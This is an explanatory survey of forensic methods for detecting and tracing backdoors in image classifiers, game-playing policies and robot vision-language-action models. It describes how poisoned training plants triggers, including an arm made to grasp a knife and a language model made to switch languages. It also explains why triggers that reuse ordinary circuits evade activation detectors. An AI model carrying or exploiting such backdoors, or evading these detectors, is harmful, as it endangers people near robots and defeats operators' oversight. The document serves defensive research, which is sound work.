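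*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a tool that rebuilds a network from a memory image, which is a copy of everything in a computer's memory at one moment. AiP needs images of both the main memory and the graphics processor's memory. The graphics processor stores the weights as long runs of numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. The main memory holds the information about these boundaries, often scattered among hundreds of thousands of unrelated objects.

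AiP goes through four steps:

1. It finds the running program and searches the program's list of objects for the one that describes the network.
2. It reads the name, type and shape of each layer from that object.
3. It looks for stored arrays with matching shapes, and discards any that the program has already released or that point to invalid addresses.
4. It copies the numbers for each layer into an empty network of the same design on the investigator's computer.

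The researchers tested AiP on 30 models, made by running five network designs on three versions of each of the two most popular software frameworks. The largest had about 95 million weights. AiP recovered every weight of every model, and each rebuilt model had the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took between about one minute and six hours.

In another experiment, researchers took a memory image of two networks every five minutes as the networks kept training. They poisoned a tenth of the new training data during four of these intervals. After the first poisoned interval, the trigger worked about 98% of the time on one network and every time on the other. The networks' ordinary accuracy hardly changed, and the backdoors remained after two more intervals of clean training. An investigator who tested a copy made five minutes before the poisoning began would have found nothing wrong.

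AiP recovers a network's weights and layout, but not the code that a company writes for its own custom layers. Without that code, the rebuilt network won't run. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) describes a tool called Zen that recovers the missing code. Python programs keep the compiled instructions for each function in memory. Zen collects these instructions, keeps the ones that the network's layers use, and compares them with a library of public models. It then patches the code of the closest public model until it matches the recovered code.

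In one example, Zen identified 342 of the 59,054 functions in the memory of a drone's vision system as part of the network. The closest public model was YoloV5, an object detector, with a similarity score of 0.94 out of 1. Across 21 models, 14 of them customised versions of public ones, Zen identified the right public model every time and rebuilt a working copy that matched or very nearly matched the original's performance. The older approach of converting a recovered network to a standard file format failed for 13 of the 14 customised models.

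Oygenblik and colleagues call this step attribution, but it identifies the public model that the maker started from, not an attacker. This could help if a backdoor arrived with a downloaded model, because the investigator would know which download to examine. Zen's library contained the original model in every test, so the results don't show how Zen handles a model whose origin is missing from the library.

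Neither tool has recovered a network that controls a machine. Twelve of AiP's 30 models, covering two of its five designs, classified photographs of traffic signs, the only driving-related data in either study. AiP's other models classified small photographs and film reviews. Zen's tests used general photographs, text and, for five models, images taken from drones.

Both tools also need an intact memory image taken while the program is running, from a machine that doesn't encrypt its memory in hardware. If the delivery company switches off its robot after a dropped parcel, it can no longer take that image. For small devices, *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool that recovers a network from the compiled program that runs it, by observing the program as it executes. Such a tool can also help someone steal a network or craft inputs to attack it.

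### Reconstructing a trigger

With a working copy, an investigator can search for an input that would activate a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, tries each possible answer in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that answer for every image:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\ y\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is an ordinary image and $y$ is the answer under test. The mask $m$ sets which pixels the patch covers, $p$ sets their colours, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss $L$ is low when the classifier answers $y$. The last term penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

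Suppose it takes a patch of 55 to 70 pixels to make a model classify other signs as a stop sign, a yield sign or a no-entry sign, but only 6 pixels to make it classify them as a speed limit sign. Somebody may have planted a backdoor that makes the model output "speed limit", and the 6-pixel patch is a candidate trigger.

Oygenblik and colleagues used AiP and Neural Cleanse together in a simulated investigation of a self-driving car that misread a sign. They trained 24 sign classifiers on poisoned data, using four kinds of trigger and three levels of poisoning, so that the classifiers would label signs with a trigger as speed limits. Neural Cleanse flagged the speed limit class in all 24. In four of them it also flagged a class that was not the backdoor's target, but the patches for those classes were much larger. A black-box method that could only send images to the model missed every backdoor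 and took between 41 and 58 hours per model. Neural Cleanse took about an hour and a half, plus up to six hours to recover the model.

The result is less certain than it looks. The paper reports 32 correct detections, but only 24 of the 32 models in its results were poisoned. The results list no suspicious answers for the eight clean models, but also no running times, so Neural Cleanse may never have been run on them. The method flagged the speed limit even in a model where the trigger worked on only 1.3% of images. Perhaps a small patch can push almost any image towards that answer, with or without poisoning. Running the same test on the clean models would show whether it can.

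Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that an investigator could compare a reconstructed patch with photographs of the signs near a crash. A match would be strong evidence that the sign affected the classifier, but the search may find a different patch that uses the same shortcut.

Neural Cleanse doesn't transfer easily to robots, because it needs a list of possible outputs to compare. A gripper command has only two, open and closed, so there are only two patch sizes to compare, and neither can be an outlier. A VLA's movements don't form a short list. As *TMT* points out, a backdoor in a VLA doesn't have to produce the same action each time, because the action depends on where the robot is and what it has already done.

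### Searching for a trigger move

In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) adapted trigger reconstruction to reinforcement learning. They studied the two-player contests in which Wang, Javed and colleagues had planted backdoors that made a simulated figure start losing once its opponent performed a trigger sequence of movements. The length of the sequence is unknown, so nobody can try every possibility.

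One detection method trains a new opponent to find movements that trigger a backdoor in a suspect policy. The suspect policy stays fixed while the opponent acts for a set number of steps and earns reward whenever the suspect loses reward. The opponent then stops acting for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's rewards. If the suspect still does badly during this period, the opponent earns a bonus, because its earlier movements may have set off a backdoor. The wait is necessary because a triggered policy takes time to collapse. In the researchers' trials, the collapse became clear after about 40 steps.

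The search can fail by chance, so Guo and colleagues repeat it under different random starting conditions and calculate the share of searches that find a trigger. They report that this separated all the backdoored players from the clean ones. The method needs a simulator and a measure of the suspect player's performance, but not the player's weights.

Guo and colleagues also used the movements they found to repair the policy. Wang and colleagues had tried further training on clean games, but it had not removed the backdoor, so Guo and colleagues mixed the movements into the training games. They report a win rate at least 3% higher than after the earlier repair.

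A successful search does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that made clean policies fall over without touching them, and PolicyCleanse counts a fall as a sign of a trigger in the humanoid contests. An investigator would therefore need to run the same search on several known clean policies, ideally trained the same way as the suspect one, and compare the success rates.

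The delivery robot poses another problem because its suspected trigger is a sign rather than another agent's behaviour. The search would also have to control the scenery, in a simulator realistic enough that the policy reacts as it does on the street.

### Comparing activations

A trigger must change something inside the network to change the robot's movements. An investigator can therefore record the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, during ordinary runs and check whether those from a suspect run look different. The investigator doesn't need to guess the trigger but does need a good sample of ordinary runs, since anything missing from the sample may look suspicious, as unfamiliar but non-adversarial opponents did in Gleave and colleagues' experiment.

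Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, used activations to detect triggers in VLAs and then locate them in the image. Their method splits the camera image into small squares and estimates, at every layer, how uncertain the network is about each square. The measure is

$$u = \frac{V}{S+V},$$

where $V$ is the number of words and word fragments the language model can choose from, and $S$ grows as the network leans more strongly towards particular ones. Suppose $V$ is 4. A square with $S = 8$ has an uncertainty of 0.33, and one with $S = 96$ has an uncertainty of 0.04.

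In an ordinary scene, the uncertainty varies from square to square. Fu and colleagues found that the uncertainty became almost uniform when a trigger appeared. They suggest that the trigger adds the same strong signal to every part of the image, which masks the differences. Their detector combines a measure of this uniformity with two others, the amount of evidence that builds up in later layers and the variation in the first layer. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set from clean runs.

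After an alarm, the method looks for squares that receive more attention in the later layers than in the network as a whole. It covers groups of at most 16 of the 256 squares and recalculates the score each time. If covering a group brings the score back to normal, the method paints over that region using the surrounding image and lets the robot continue. If no group does, it reports a problem and can stop the robot.

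They tested it in simulation on BadVLA, which makes the robot fail, and on INFUSE, a backdoor that survives later training on clean data.

| Backdoor | Triggered rollouts detected | False alarms | Success with trigger, undefended | Success with trigger, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 1,989 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 0% | 84.0–97.6% |
| INFUSE | 2,000 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 0% | 86.6–97.4% |

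The ranges cover four sets of tasks. Zero false alarms in 2,000 rollouts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. Setting a reliable threshold also requires enough clean samples. In a separate test on recorded activations, a threshold set from 5 clean samples gave false alarms on 17.2% of clean inputs, compared with 2.5% for a threshold set from 40.

On a real robot arm, the trigger was a purple wooden block. Without it, the poisoned arm succeeded in only 17 of 30 attempts at a task with toy strawberries, but in 28 of 30 at a task with coloured blocks. With the trigger present, it succeeded once at each task. The defence raised those counts to 15 and 24.

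An investigator could run the method on saved camera frames, because its search for a region automates the test of masking the sign. But it can detect only triggers that occupy a small part of the image, so it would miss a trigger that was a word in the instruction or a pose of the robot's joints.

### Watching the layers change

*TMT* describes a detector of the same name that learns what the policy's internal activity looks like during ordinary rollouts, instead of looking for a region. It makes two checks each time the policy receives an observation.

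The first check concerns the policy's input. The VLA turns the image and instruction into a list of tokens, each of which is a row of numbers. During training, the detector mixes clean tokens $X$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and teaches a small network $f$ to predict $\epsilon - X$, with the average of the previous observation's tokens, $c$, as context. If there is no noise in the mixture, the best prediction is simply $-X$. The score for a new observation is therefore

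$$s = \frac{\|X + f(X, 0; c)\|^2}{Nd},$$

where 0 is the amount of noise, $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each. For ordinary tokens, $f$ returns something close to $-X$ and the score is near zero. For unfamiliar ones, the prediction tends to be worse and the score rises.

The second check tests how the policy processes its input. Another small network learns how each layer normally changes the tokens it receives. The score rises if one chosen layer changes them in a way this network didn't predict. An alarm sounds if either check's score exceeds its threshold.

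The researchers trained the detector on three tasks from the simulated LIBERO benchmark and tested it on seven unfamiliar ones. They also tested it after training it on all the tasks. The attacks were BadVLA; GoBA, which directs the arm to a "toxic box"; and DropVLA, which opens the arm's gripper.

| Backdoor | Unfamiliar tasks: detection | Unfamiliar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: detection | Familiar tasks: false alarms |
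|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 1.6% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.25% |

Detection is harder on unfamiliar tasks because a new task also changes the tokens. For GoBA, the input check alone detected 0.57% of triggered rollouts on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 95.4% on familiar ones. The layer check accounted for almost all the detection on unfamiliar tasks.

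However, the layer check requires choosing a layer to watch, which the detector does after it has flagged and confirmed a suspicious rollout on a familiar task. The figures for unfamiliar tasks therefore apply to a detector that has already been exposed to the backdoor once. A company that had never had such an incident might get considerably worse results, particularly against GoBA.

The researchers also tried GoBA on a real arm, where an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife and move it towards the middle of the workspace. The detector flagged every triggered rollout and no clean ones. An older, simpler method that looks for unusual robot states did equally well. The false-alarm rates given for the other methods imply that there were 60 clean rollouts, so the detector's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

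*TMT* includes a comparison with Fu and colleagues' detector on the same simulated attacks. The detector caught every triggered rollout on BadVLA, but on GoBA it flagged 18% of triggered rollouts and 50.86% of clean ones, so an alarm made a trigger less likely. These results call for some caution because a rival team rebuilt the detector and ran the test. Still, they suggest that the detector's success against the two attacks Fu and colleagues tested doesn't carry over to every backdoor with a visible trigger.

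Attackers who know which detector they face can weaken it. Fu and colleagues do not claim that their detector withstands such attackers, although it held up in a small test.

A company can also try to remove a backdoor once it knows the trigger. *TMT* describes a repair in which a copy of the poisoned policy learns to act in triggered scenes as the original does in clean ones. The success rate with the trigger present rose from less than 1% to between 92.2% and 95.5%. The method needs pairs of scenes with and without the trigger, so it can't remove a backdoor that nobody has identified. The supplier should keep the original policy, since the repaired one no longer shows the fault.

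### How many alarms are real

The false-alarm rate matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose that one rollout in 1,000 contains a GoBA trigger, and the detector performs as it did on unfamiliar tasks. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.8343 \times 0.001}{0.8343 \times 0.001 + 0.0857 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about 1%. In 100,000 rollouts there would be 100 triggered ones, of which the detector would flag about 83. It would also flag about 8,560 of the 99,900 clean ones. A robot that made 50 deliveries a day would set off about four false alarms daily, and its operators would probably soon stop checking them.

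A second test would help, but not enough. Suppose it detects 90% of triggers, has a 5% false-alarm rate, and errs independently of the first. About 15% of the rollouts that both tests flagged would then contain a trigger.

The 1% figure depends on the model as well as the attack. On another VLA, VLA-Adapter, the detector flagged 83.33% of GoBA rollouts and 0.67% of clean ones. If one rollout in 1,000 were triggered, about 11% of the flagged rollouts would be real attacks. On a third VLA, π0.5, the detector flagged no clean rollouts.

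Even with a measured false-alarm rate of zero, most alarms could be false. The DropVLA percentages are consistent with a test on 250 clean rollouts, and zero false alarms in 250 is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%. At 1.2%, only about 6% of alarms would be real.

The calculation changes when an investigator uses the same detector after a failure. Suppose the delivery robot has dropped a parcel near a certain sign, and other evidence puts the probability of a trigger at 50%. An alarm on the saved record of that rollout would raise it to about 91%. This assumes that clean rollouts ending in a dropped parcel set off no more false alarms than other clean rollouts, but they may well set off more, since a slipping parcel is unusual. The supplier could check by running the detector on drops with a known innocent cause, such as a worn gripper.

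### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Activations are hard to interpret because a single number inside a network usually plays a part in many unrelated behaviours. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits activations into more meaningful pieces, called features. It is a small network trained to copy the activations $h$ of a larger one through an intermediate list $z$:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

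ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The list $z$ is usually much longer than $h$, so different entries can represent different things. One feature might be active when the text is in French, and another when a robot's hand is above a container.

An investigator who suspects a particular trigger can run the model with and without it and see which features change. They can then switch off one of those features to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Without a suspected trigger, they would have to search thousands of features with no obvious sign of which one somebody planted.

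Studies in 2026 examined backdoors that make a language model switch to another language when a trigger appears, and one of them used sparse autoencoders. The studies found that the triggers reuse circuits (parts of the network) that the model already has for normal tasks, so the backdoor mainly adds a new way to activate them.

Detectors that look for unusual activity may miss a backdoor that uses a model's normal circuits. If a trigger makes a model answer in French, the parts that produce French work as they would for a French-speaking customer, even though the user didn't ask for French. A detector would have to notice the connection between the trigger and the French circuit, or compare the active circuit with what the user requested. Removing the circuit would remove the backdoor, but also the model's ability to speak French.

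The same thing seems plausible in VLAs, since they contain language models and many planted actions are ones the robot performs anyway. For example, the delivery robot opens its gripper at every delivery address. A backdoor that opens the gripper at a certain sign could use the same circuit. If so, the activations just before the drop would look much like those before a successful delivery.

The detection results partly fit this explanation. BadVLA trains the network to separate its representations of triggered and clean images, and several methods detected it perfectly. GoBA makes the arm grasp and carry a box competently, using skills it needs for normal tasks. *TMT* reports that ReDiffuser, which detects unusual behaviour, caught 100% of BadVLA rollouts on unfamiliar tasks but only 15.14% of GoBA rollouts. The layer check still caught most GoBA rollouts, so a trigger that uses ordinary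 skills may leave some trace.

But this evidence is indirect, and no published study seems to have traced a backdoor's circuit in a robot policy. A language model has learned its languages thoroughly before anyone adds a trigger, whereas a robot policy might not know the action the attacker wants. *AttackVLA* argues that backdoors can teach new movements. A new movement would need some new circuitry, which might be easier to notice. The backdoored players of Wang and colleagues also learned to lose on purpose, which no normal game would have taught them. A feedback gain computed from recordings has no separate circuits to inspect, because it is a single matrix that acts in the same way at every step.

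If triggers do activate ordinary skills, a simple rule outside the network may protect some robots better than a detector inside it. The delivery company could program the robot not to open its gripper more than a few metres from a delivery address. That rule would stop the drops even if nobody knew what the trigger was. A rule against GoBA would be much harder to write, because users sometimes ask the robot to pick up a knife.

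### From the model to the data and the attacker

The methods answer different questions, and some only prepare the way for others.

| Method | What it can show about the model | What it can show about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AiP and Zen | Nothing by themselves, but they supply the exact network to test | Nothing |
| Neural Cleanse | One answer is unusually easy to force | A candidate patch, perhaps not the attacker's |
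| PolicyCleanse | Some behaviour by an opponent makes the policy fail | A candidate behaviour |
| TrustVLA's detector | Its activity left the normal range | The part of the image responsible |
| TMT's detector | Its activity was unusual during a rollout | When the activity became unusual, but not which object or word caused it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features respond to a suspected trigger | Nothing, unless somebody already suspects a trigger |

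A positive result from any of these tests is evidence that the policy responds strangely to something, but not that anyone planned it, since a habit learned innocently from the demonstrations could look the same. A negative result doesn't rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors in certain small networks escape every efficient test, and the tests described here are far from exhaustive.

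None of the methods identifies the corrupted training records, but a candidate trigger makes them easier to find. If the supplier recovers the region of the image that sets off the gripper, it can search its demonstrations for similar signs and check what the gripper does in each. It can then confirm the result with one of the traceback programs, or by retraining without those demonstrations.

If a system keeps learning after delivery, a series of memory images can narrow down when harmful data reached it. In the experiment with images taken every five minutes, the backdoor was absent from one image and fully working in the next, so the harmful data must have arrived between the two. The supplier would then need to check only the records from those five minutes. Few companies save memory images regularly, but the robot could save a copy of its weights each night, which would narrow the search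 to one day's data.

The network contains no record of who supplied that data. To find out, the investigator has to check the upload logs, signatures and account records. Testing the network can at most shorten the list of uploads to check.
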